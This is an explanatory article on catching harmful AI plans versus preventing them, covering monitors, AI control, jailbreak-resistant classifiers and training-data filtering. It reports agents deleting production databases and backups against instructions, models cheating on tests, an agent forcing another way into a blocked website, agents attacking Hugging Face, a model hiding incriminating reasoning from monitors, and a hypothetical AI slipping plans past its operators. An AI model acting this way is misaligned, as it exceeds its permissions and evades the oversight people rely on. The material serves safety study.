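# Catching harmful AI plans after they form instead of preventing them

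## What it means to catch a plan instead of preventing it

Companies use large language models to power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and now also run them as agents that execute commands, edit files, browse the web and write software over long tasks with little supervision. A model that can plan useful work can often plan damaging work too. A harmful plan is a sequence of steps that would cause serious harm if the model or its user carried them out, whether the user asked for the plan or the model adopted it.

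Developers have two broad strategies against harmful AI plans. Restriction limits in advance what a model can know, reason about, reach or do. Detection and blocking lets the model reason freely and stops a harmful plan before it takes effect. In practice, developers use both. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists three safeguards: monitoring, security measures that limit what a system can access, and alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Alignment and security act in advance, while monitoring acts on what the model is already thinking or doing. The choice between strategies is therefore mostly about which safeguard has to hold when the others fail.

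### From thought to effect

Suppose a company's server is running out of space and an administrator tells an agent to free some. The agent can list and delete files, and the largest are the company's backups. A plan to delete them would pass through four stages: internal activity, written reasoning, a tool call, and an effect in the world.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. People can't read activations as they would a sentence, but developers can train an activation probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input instead of the model's text. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability of harm. A probe could in principle give a high score before the agent has written anything about backups.

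The next place to look for a plan is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Here the agent might write that the backups fill most of the disk and that removing them would finish the job fastest. A monitor, an automated system that checks an agent's reasoning, actions or internal activity for suspicious cases, can flag that sentence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, recommends this kind of monitoring but acknowledges that it misses some misbehaviour. Reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts, but it is less certain evidence than an action, because the agent may still reject the idea. A monitor that halted every agent at the first mention of deleting backups would also halt the agents that were about to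 decide against it.

The third stage is the tool call, the command that the agent sends to another program. In the example, this is a delete command that names the backup folder. The agent has now committed to the deletion, but the files still exist, and they survive as long as the software holds the command for a monitor or a person to clear. A chatbot that sends no commands reaches the equivalent stage when it writes its answer. The detector there is an output classifier, a model that scores another model's answers, often as they are written, and stops those it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one, built by Anthropic, that scores the answer alongside the user's question. It does this in batches of tokens as the model writes, so it can cut the answer off partway.

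After that the files are gone, and a detector can only raise an alarm and help with the recovery. This stage can come very quickly. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* recounts how a coding agent, without being asked, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, but an explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of what the model was computing at the time. A post on SAP Community describes a similar case in which the hosting platform eventually recovered the data, although the initial response took more than 30 hours.

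Timing therefore matters as much as accuracy. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. That may be soon enough to interrupt a slow intrusion into a computer network, but it would be too late for a company that loses its data in nine seconds, unless another mechanism holds the command before it runs.

Restriction acts earlier than any of these detectors, before the task begins. The administrator can give the agent an account that can delete only temporary files, or keep the backups on a machine that the agent cannot reach. The agent then cannot delete the backups, whatever it plans. But the administrator must foresee the danger, and the agent cannot delete old backups even when it should. Developers can also try to restrict the model's knowledge by removing a dangerous capability, though that has proved much harder.

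An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a restriction in this sense, because the agent is still able to disobey it. CSET's *AI Control*, an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, mentions an agent that deleted a software company's live database despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval. The explainer recommends an arrangement that combines restriction with detection, in which the agent can propose changes to a company's code but lacks permission to apply them permanently until a person has reviewed them.

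### Two sources of harmful plans

The plan to delete the backups could come from a disgruntled employee who orders the agent to wipe them, or from the agent itself, which might decide to delete them to free space. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call the first case misuse and the second misalignment. They label the driver of misuse "The user is an adversary" and the driver of misalignment "The AI is an adversary".

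In misuse, the adversary is a person. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a determined user responds with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to help anyway. If one attempt fails, the user can rephrase and try again, and Cunningham and colleagues note that adversaries typically find new attacks against defences that used to work. But the user can influence the model only through what it reads, and the model has no aim of its own that would lead it to hide the plan. Sometimes the adversary is an outsider rather than the user or the developer. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites a case in which an outsider steered Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract credentials.

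AI models have already made plans that nobody requested. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, all five frontier models tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks unprompted, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI cautions that "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* describes an OpenAI agent that was assigned to summarise public data on medical spending and tried another way into an Australian government website after the site denied it access. In both cases, the models used off-limits means to pursue an assigned task, which is less serious than having a concealed goal of their own. According to CSET, AI control researchers worry mainly about concealed goals.

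An agent can cause unrequested harm by mistake or through misalignment. If it deletes the backup folder because it takes it for old junk, it has made a mistake, which Shah and colleagues treat as a separate area of risk because the system did not know what its actions would lead to. If it recognises the files as the company's only copies and deletes them anyway, knowing the developer did not intend this, it is misaligned by their definition. The delete command is the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only commands can stop either. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that good monitoring detects.

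The source of a plan mainly affects what evidence a developer can trust. When a user is the adversary, the model's reasoning is fairly good evidence of what it is doing, but when the model itself may be the adversary, its reasoning could be part of the concealment. A second copy of the same model may not be a reliable monitor either, since it might share the aim or cooperate with the copy it watches. Developers therefore look for a trusted monitor, one they have good reason to think is not working against them. This is usually a weaker model, which will miss some things, but CSET explains that trusted models are older and better understood, and that safeguards can allow for their errors.

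### AI control

AI control is the strategy of making a model unable to cause unacceptable harm even if it tries to. The nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term in December 2023. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, it urged AI companies to adopt this standard for their most powerful models. According to CSET, alignment aims to keep an agent from attempting something undesirable, while control aims to keep the attempt from succeeding.

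Catching a plan instead of preventing it changes what a developer has to show. To argue that the disk-cleaning agent is aligned, the company needs evidence about its tendencies, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently at work. The company can instead argue that the agent is controlled, by assuming the worst about its aims and asking whether it could get past the safeguards. Redwood Research's *AI Control* describes this as measuring a model's capability to subvert the safeguards instead of its propensity to do so. The company still needs a trustworthy estimate of what the model can do, which gets harder to obtain as models improve.

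Control includes limiting what a model can access as well as detecting harmful plans. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, using monitoring and access control together as a second line of defence behind training. An agent with no permissions would be fully controlled, but it couldn't do a task such as freeing disk space. Detection lets a developer grant the permissions the work requires and still have a chance of stopping the agent from abusing them.

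### Measuring a detector

Suppose the agent issues 10,100 delete commands in a year, and 100 of them would destroy something the company needs. If a monitor flags 90 of those 100, its recall (the share of harmful cases it flags) is 90% and its miss rate is 10%. If it also flags 50 of the 10,000 harmless commands, its false positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags) is 0.5%.

Improving one of these rates tends to worsen the other. A detector normally produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also interrupts more harmless ones. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the forerunner of the Anthropic system above, the developers searched for the thresholds that gave the highest recall on a set of jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. One limit allowed the false positive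 rate on a set of multi-turn conversations to rise at most 0.5 percentage points above that of the unguarded system. OpenAI chose a different balance for the first layer of its agent monitoring. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, its probes are meant to catch as many risks as possible, even if they raise some false alarms, which later layers then examine.

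Coverage is the share of a model's activity that a detector examines, and high recall cannot make up for low coverage. If the monitor in the example watches only half of the agent's sessions, and the harmful commands are spread evenly across them, it catches 45 of the 100. In August 2026, after its own agents carried out a cyberattack on the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all training runs and other uses of its models that involved tools. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported monitoring across most deployment settings, including every internal deployment with tools.

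Some of the difficulty comes from the model being monitored rather than the detector. Monitorability is how well misbehaviour can be recognised from a model's reasoning, actions and other evidence. In OpenAI's example, a model that states in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without stating the intention. The same monitor could have much higher recall on the first model than on the second.

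Residual risk is the harm still expected after all safeguards have acted. It includes harm from cases a detector missed, activity it never examined and alarms that came too late. These failures are weighted by the damage they do, because one missed deletion of a company's only backup may put it out of business, while ten missed deletions of temporary files may do no harm.

### What the strategy stakes on interruption

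A developer who relies on detection and blocking accepts that harmful reasoning will occur. The company in the example claims only that the delete command will not run, even if its agent considers deleting the backups. There is a good case for this approach, since thinking about a deletion does not destroy any data, and the reasoning that could plan one also makes an agent useful for protecting data.

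The objection to catching plans after they form is that safety then depends on interrupting every harmful plan. If an agent lacks a permission, every plan that needs it fails, including plans nobody imagined. A detector has to recognize each new plan, and Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust". But restrictions fail too. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated computing environment) alone to contain highly capable models. A fair comparison is therefore between a detector with a known miss rate and a restriction that may have an undiscovered flaw.

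Anyone who chooses to detect and block harmful plans, or judges a developer who has chosen to, has to work out which plans will get through, what the downsides are, and how long the method will keep working.

The residual risk comes from the harmful plans that get through, and it depends on coverage and response time as well as recall. A developer who publishes recall without the other two leaves out most of what readers need to estimate that risk.

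OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the model activity it monitors. Srikumar and Nguyen also count the expense of storing records of everything an agent does and paying people to review alarms. Searching later for what monitoring missed costs money too. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's search through past activity for unauthorised access costs more than $500,000 a day.

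How long this strategy works depends on whether models stay monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) draws on AISI's tests of unreleased models and reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. A developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument covers the model and use that the developer tested, so a more capable model needs a new safety case.

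## Deciding whether harmful plans can be prevented from forming

A developer who could stop harmful plans from forming would not need to catch them. Strict permissions achieve nearly the same result, because a plan the agent cannot carry out does no harm. Restricting what a model knows or how it reasons is harder. The usual objection is that the abilities behind harmful plans also make a model useful, which is largely true of planning but much less true of specialised knowledge.

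### Why planning is hard to restrict

Planning is a search for steps that lead from the current situation to a goal, and it works equally well for harmless and harmful goals. An agent that has to free disk space might list the largest files, work out which programs depend on them, check what its account may delete, and choose an order that breaks nothing. A saboteur would start by gathering the same information, then use the dependencies to find the most damaging deletion.

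Removing a step that harmful and useful plans share would also make the agent worse at useful work. An agent that could not trace dependencies would be worse at sabotage, but it would also delete more important files by accident. Similarly, an agent without the persistence to try a second approach when the first failed would not try to get around a website's access controls, but it would also give up on many ordinary programming tasks.

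Defensive work depends on this overlap. To protect the backups, an engineer has to work out how an intruder would destroy them, and a model can't check the defence without understanding the attack. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge needed to make vaccines also overlaps with that needed to develop biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives another example, coding, which is highly valuable for legitimate work but which people could misuse for cyberattacks.

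*CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle security requests, is built around this problem. It tests security analysis separately from requests to exploit a flaw, and scores answers by how much they would reduce an attacker's remaining work. A model scores well if it stays useful to defenders while refusing to advance an unauthorised attack. Because the benchmark grades answers, a model can reason about an attack to explain it to a defender and still score well.

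### The nearest unblocked strategy

A developer might accept all this and forbid only specific plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, expects this to fail. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, he imagines an AI that aims to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps to take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. The AI turns to cocaine, then to researching a drug that isn't on any list, and later to paying humans to administer heroin. Each patch works until the AI is capable enough to find an option the patch doesn't cover.

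Let U₁ be the criterion by which the AI ranks its options, and X₁ the option that ranks highest. The programmers object to X₁ and add a penalty P₁, a large negative score for every option in a category that they think covers the problem. The AI now ranks its options by U₂ = U₁ + P₁. But the features that made X₁ rank highest still raise an option's score under U₂. Once the AI can conceive of more options, the new highest-ranking option is likely to be very similar to X₁ but just outside the category.

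Yudkowsky lists three preconditions. First, the AI must be searching for whatever satisfies its criterion, so that it moves to another option when one is blocked. Second, the options must be too varied for the programmers to describe them all. They could check every square in noughts and crosses, but not every chemical or trick that has the same effect as heroin. Third, the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value, because otherwise they could put that in the criterion and would not need patches.

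Language models do not obviously meet the first precondition. Developers shape their behaviour with examples and rewards instead of writing a criterion like U₁, and a model may learn the general idea behind a prohibition as well as its exact boundary. One commenter on the entry argues that a system which maximises a stated goal minus a list of exceptions looks doomed, so reasonable developers will explore other designs. Yudkowsky replies that he expects advanced systems to end up searching for the best option in a complicated domain even if their designers intended something else. Current agents give his view some support. After an Australian government website denied it access, the OpenAI agent tried another way in, which is a small-scale example of what he describes.

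His remedy is to have an AI choose only from approved strategies, instead of from every strategy that nobody has forbidden yet. The disk-cleaning agent, for example, would get an account that can only delete temporary files, rather than a list of folders it must not touch. The argument therefore supports strict permissions over forbidding plans one by one.

### Deception from harmless steps

Nate Soares's *Deep deceptiveness* (2023) extends the worry from actions to thoughts. Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was answering researchers who suggested simply training AIs not to be deceptive. He knew of the objection that penalising deceptive thoughts may only teach an AI to hide them, but he thought there was a deeper obstacle.

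He illustrates it with an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory run by people. Training has made the AI unable to pursue any thought about getting round its operators. It notices that long instructions lead to long delays, but it cannot think about the cause, which is that the operators are reviewing the instructions. It can still investigate the delays, as is ordinary good practice. When its reasoning keeps breaking off, it translates the situation into an abstract puzzle, much like a strategy game, because this method has worked on other problems. The solution gets the instructions past the operators with less scrutiny. The AI never has a thought it would recognise as deceptive, because its training against deception did not cover abstract puzzles.

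Soares calls the story unlikely and overly specific. His general claim is that "Deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts." If deceiving its operators would advance an AI's objectives, that is a fact about the world, and a good general reasoner is good at finding and using such facts. Developers can train an AI to avoid recognisable thoughts of deception without making it much less useful. To prevent deception that arises in other ways, they would have to train it not to combine useful methods in new ways, which Soares calls "crippling" because much of intelligence consists of doing that. He adds that success with less capable systems is weak evidence that the training will work on more capable ones, since less capable systems have fewer methods to combine.

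*Thoughts on solving deep deception*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, makes a related point with an experiment. Simulated organisms, selected for how well they replicated, came to mislead their overseer without intending to. The approach that eventually worked was to notice when the specific bad outcome was starting and shut it down.

### Considering a plan and adopting it

A model represents a plan when it can describe the steps and predict their effects, and adopts the plan when it starts choosing actions to carry it out. For example, a model that reviews a company's backup policy may write out exactly how an intruder would destroy the backups, and then recommend a lock that prevents it. The argument from general planning ability shows that a capable model will be able to represent harmful plans, but not whether it will adopt them, because that depends on its goals.

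The distinction offers less protection against misuse. A malicious user who asks for a plan has already adopted it and needs only the description, so a model with no harmful aims can do damage just by answering. The distinction matters a great deal for misalignment, and Soares relies on it. He accepts two solutions. One is to build an AI that could ask itself whether to deceive its operators, think about the question as hard as it liked, and correctly conclude that it shouldn't. The other is to build an AI that never combines its thoughts in a way that leads to deception, which he believes would require understanding its workings much more deeply than most people expect.

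The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops an approach close to the first of these in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He wants to shape an AI's motives so that it rejects harmful options even when they would succeed, and he divides the task into four steps. First, developers get the AI to follow instructions in situations where disobedience would not be catastrophic. Second, they make sure that it is not faking good behaviour to mislead them about what it would do later. Third, they ensure that it also follows instructions when it has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Fourth, they write instructions that rule out catastrophic behaviour. Carlsmith expects this last step to be comparatively easy because sabotage and attempts to seize power would violate most reasonable instructions.

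The third step is difficult because developers cannot test it directly. If they gave an AI a real chance to escape their control and it took the chance, the test itself would be the disaster. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". He thinks it is not hopeless in principle, because he is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him, although Bob has never had the chance. But developers may be unable to judge whether an AI's behaviour is good when the work is complicated, and they have little insight into how it reaches its decisions. The AI may also be working against them. As it becomes more capable, it has dangerous options in more situations, so developers can safely test it in fewer.

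Unlike someone judging a friend, developers can test an AI in an enormous range of situations at computer speed, then change one detail and run the tests again. Carlsmith thinks they could learn a great deal from such experiments about how an AI will behave, but he also says his approach needs significant scientific progress and may not deserve to be called a plan. He points out that developers still cannot make models reliably resist jailbreaks, even though the models can behave correctly and developers can recognise when they do.

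### What better training achieved with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment as the primary way to prevent misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer of protection. Astra is the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under OpenAI's safety framework. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because Astra has more capacity for harm than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, comparing the two is a useful check on whether alignment can improve while capability grows.

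OpenAI compared the models in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. In simulations of this kind, OpenAI has different models continue past sessions from the same point, which allows a fairer comparison than live use, where the tasks and users also change between models. A new model may issue commands that weren't in the original session, so a separate language model makes up the responses, using a snapshot of the code and a record of the earlier commands.

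The result is good evidence of improvement, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The overview gives only the ratio, so readers can't tell how often either model misbehaved. Flags also depend on what a monitor can recognise, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI has not reported such a large drop in recall, and its other tests also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. A real improvement is therefore the more likely explanation, though some of the difference could come from misbehaviour that is harder to see.

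A model may also realise that it is in a simulation, because invented responses can contain inconsistencies, and it may then behave better or worse than in real use. In a recent OpenAI study, for example, models that often tried to work out the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Some serious failures are so rare that they may not occur in ordinary work, which is why OpenAI also has auditor agents search for ways to make a model misbehave.

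### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves its knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses a capability without removing it. Anyone who can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can train it further and may bring the capability back.

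Unlearning is an attempt to erase a capability from a finished model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing protections of this kind. Unlearning can also damage abilities the developer wants to keep. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), dangerous and harmless scientific tasks share vocabulary and ways of reasoning, so unlearning also makes a model worse at harmless science unless developers constrain the changes they make to it.

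O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning about dangerous biology in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and filtered the training text for some of them. A keyword list flagged documents with at least two terms connected with the subject. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a second classifier to let harmless documents back into the final phase.

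The researchers measured the effect with questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that prevents a model from comparing the possible answers. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology, although the researchers caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. The models were small and not competitive with others of their size, so the result may not carry over unchanged to the most capable systems.

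The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

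Filtering was much less effective when the researchers supplied the missing facts. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about a subject they had not been trained on. An agent that can search the web may be able to find the same facts itself. Circuit breaking helped when the abstract was in the prompt, but no defence the researchers tested withstood retraining combined with supplied facts.

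The *Deep Ignorance* filter's resistance to 10,000 steps of training is impressive compared with earlier methods, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing it would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable training data is available. The data may be the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and that truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

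Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences rather than text. They trained models of between 8 million and 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of some of the training sets. When predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models improved from the smallest size to the largest by only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but by 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore mainly affected viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size. The effect was not durable, since restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, and the researchers conclude that developers may also need to control access to the data or the models.

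Filters can also work on smaller units than whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine, which they used as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, lost a little ability in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. After training to refuse medical questions, it refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training. This suggests that a model can learn to refuse to discuss a dangerous subject without first understanding it.

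Filtering still gives every user, including the vaccine researcher, the same model without the filtered knowledge. Roland and colleagues added small modules to a network and trained each one mainly on a single subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. A developer can switch a module off for the general public and leave it on for a trusted laboratory. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had almost the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. One training run provided five combinations of knowledge for about a fifth of the cost of training five separate models.

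The cybersecurity module does not necessarily contradict the claim that nobody can separate attack skills from general ability, because Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text from security papers. A model that was not trained on those papers will be worse at predicting them, but if it is good enough at programming, it may still be able to find a flaw in a program.

### Asking whether a plan needs scarce facts or general skill

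These experiments suggest a working test for whether to attempt prevention. If a harmful plan depends on scarce facts, a developer may be able to withhold them, but if it depends on general skill, removing that skill will reduce the model's usefulness too much.

O'Brien and colleagues reached a similar view when they asked why filtering had worked on biological knowledge but not on toxic language. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, while a tendency such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes emerging evidence that filtering works better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text.

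For this purpose, a fact is scarce only if few training documents contain it, the model cannot work it out from the rest of its training data, and nobody will supply it while the model is in use. The last condition can fail if the model has web access. The second may be only partly met. When Maiwald and colleagues further trained a filtered model on non-viral proteins alone, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations on one set of tests and 33% on another, though an unfiltered model with the same extra training still did better.

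Some plans for biological weapons can be prevented from forming, because they need specialised knowledge that most users do not have and most legitimate tasks do not require. Filtering this knowledge out of the training data makes most sense when the developer keeps the model's weights private and the model cannot look the subject up. If the weights are public, the protection lasts only until someone assembles the right data and trains the model on it.

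Withholding knowledge can't prevent an agent from planning to delete a company's backups. The plan requires only file commands and an idea of what the files are for, and the agent needs both for its job. Permissions can still block the deletion. Withholding knowledge can't prevent deception either, if Soares is right that deception can arise from ordinary problem-solving. It works only partly for cyberattacks. A developer can withhold the details of a known security flaw, but this does little to stop a model that can discover flaws by itself, as OpenAI believes Astra can.

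If a harmful plan requires only general skill, and the agent can't do its work with tighter permissions, the only way left to prevent the plan is to train the model not to adopt it. This training can lower the rate of harmful attempts without bringing it to zero. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks, and better training halves that rate. Over a million tasks, the expected number of attempts falls from 100 to 50. If the company then gives the agent twice as much work, the number returns to 100, and a detector has to catch them.

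## Building a classifier that stops harmful answers

When a user asks a chatbot for a harmful plan, a detector has to catch it in the time the model takes to write the answer. Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to do this. They check users' requests and the model's answers, mainly to guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic published the first version in 2025 and one that needs much less computing power in January 2026.

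The developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous subject. A single good answer is of limited use to an amateur, who needs reliable help with nearly all of the many steps in making a weapon.

### Writing the rules and the examples

The developers begin with a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what the model may and may not help with. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules on chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but permit explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines. Without the permitted categories, the classifier blocks too many harmless questions about the same subject.

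Rules are harder to write when attackers and defenders make the same requests. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply.
- High-risk dual use, such as breaking into a system to test its security.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning systems that are open to the public.
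- Benign use, such as debugging and installing security updates.

Anthropic aims to block prohibited and high-risk requests. It also blocks a large share of low-risk ones as a precaution.

The developers then turn the rules into training examples. A language model without refusal training writes questions for every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The developers translate and reword the examples, add known jailbreak styles, and have a model invent new attacks. They also include harmless material from contractors.

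Because the examples are synthetic, the developers can respond to a new danger by editing the rules in the constitution and generating a new training set, without waiting for real attacks. But the classifier depends on those rules being complete. If the developers overlooked a danger when writing them, the training set will contain few or no examples of it.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

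The 2025 system uses one classifier for the user's question and another for the answer. The answer classifier is itself a language model, with an added output that gives a raw score z after every token. A standard function converts this score into the estimated probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

pₜ = σ(zₜ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 4 gives about 98%. If the probability exceeds the threshold at any token, the software stops the answer. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so the classifier has to predict that an answer will become dangerous before the dangerous part appears.

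The software cannot take back a stop, so the highest score up to that point decides what happens. The developers built this into the training by gradually changing the prediction that the classifier is trained to get right:

pₜ = (1 − ω) σ(zₜ) + ω max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

At the start of training, ω is 0 and the classifier learns from its score at every token. ω rises to 1 by the time training is three quarters done, and from then on the classifier learns only from its highest score. Using the highest score from the start could make training unstable, because the classifier would learn from only one token at a time.

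To measure what each part contributed, the developers used a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack the system. A model with ordinary refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 14% of the prompts. Adding the question classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The software around a classifier can also fail. During testing, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

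### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges a day, and 100 of them would give a user serious help with a weapon. The developer tries three thresholds:

| Stop the answer above | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.01% | 30 | 100 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 98% | 2% | 2 | 20,000 |

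Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% catches eight more harmful answers and interrupts 19,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,400 for each extra catch. This is worthwhile only if the developer considers a missed answer more than 2,400 times as bad as a needless interruption, which is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people but much less so for a rude joke. Even at the 50% threshold, more than nine in ten of the stopped answers are harmless, because harmful requests are so rare.

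Anthropic's first prototype classifier refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot service, which made it useless as a product. The developers then added many more permitted categories, reset the thresholds and improved the training examples, and the refusal rate fell to about 1.74% with the same weapons rules. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

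These figures come from different versions, so the evidence for the 2025 system is weaker than it looks. The 44% prototype faced the human attackers. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The chemical weapons version, which a company could realistically deploy, faced only automated tests with jailbreaks prepared in advance. It cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic adds that a bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws, found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

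The best attacker of the prototype got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. The developers used this result to illustrate why partial protection could still help. If an amateur has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting one at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. An attacker who gets past the classifier on one question may well be able to use the same method on the next, so the real protection could be much weaker.

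### Judging the answer together with the question

Further testing of the 2025 design uncovered four universal jailbreaks, which testers reported took an average of 27 hours to find. Part of the problem was that the answer classifier did not receive the question. "Heat it gently for two hours" is harmless in a soup recipe but may be dangerous in other instructions, and a classifier that receives only the answer may not be able to tell the difference.

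Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the conversation. To compare the designs, they counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning jailbreaks that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight weapons questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the two-classifier design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. But the exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, because a larger model had to score every answer.

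### Saving the costly check for suspicious cases

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-heavy classifier on all of them is wasteful. The researchers arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. The first uses little compute and scores every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which determines whether to stop the answer. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without much harm because an alarm only leads to another check, which the user normally doesn't notice.

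The small classifier was about a third of the size of the large one, used about a third of the compute, and escalated about 10% of exchanges. Screening 100 exchanges therefore took about as much compute as 43 runs of the large classifier, with 33 for the small classifier's runs and 10 for the escalated exchanges. Together with a newer model and better engineering, the cascade reduced the compute to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier had needed.

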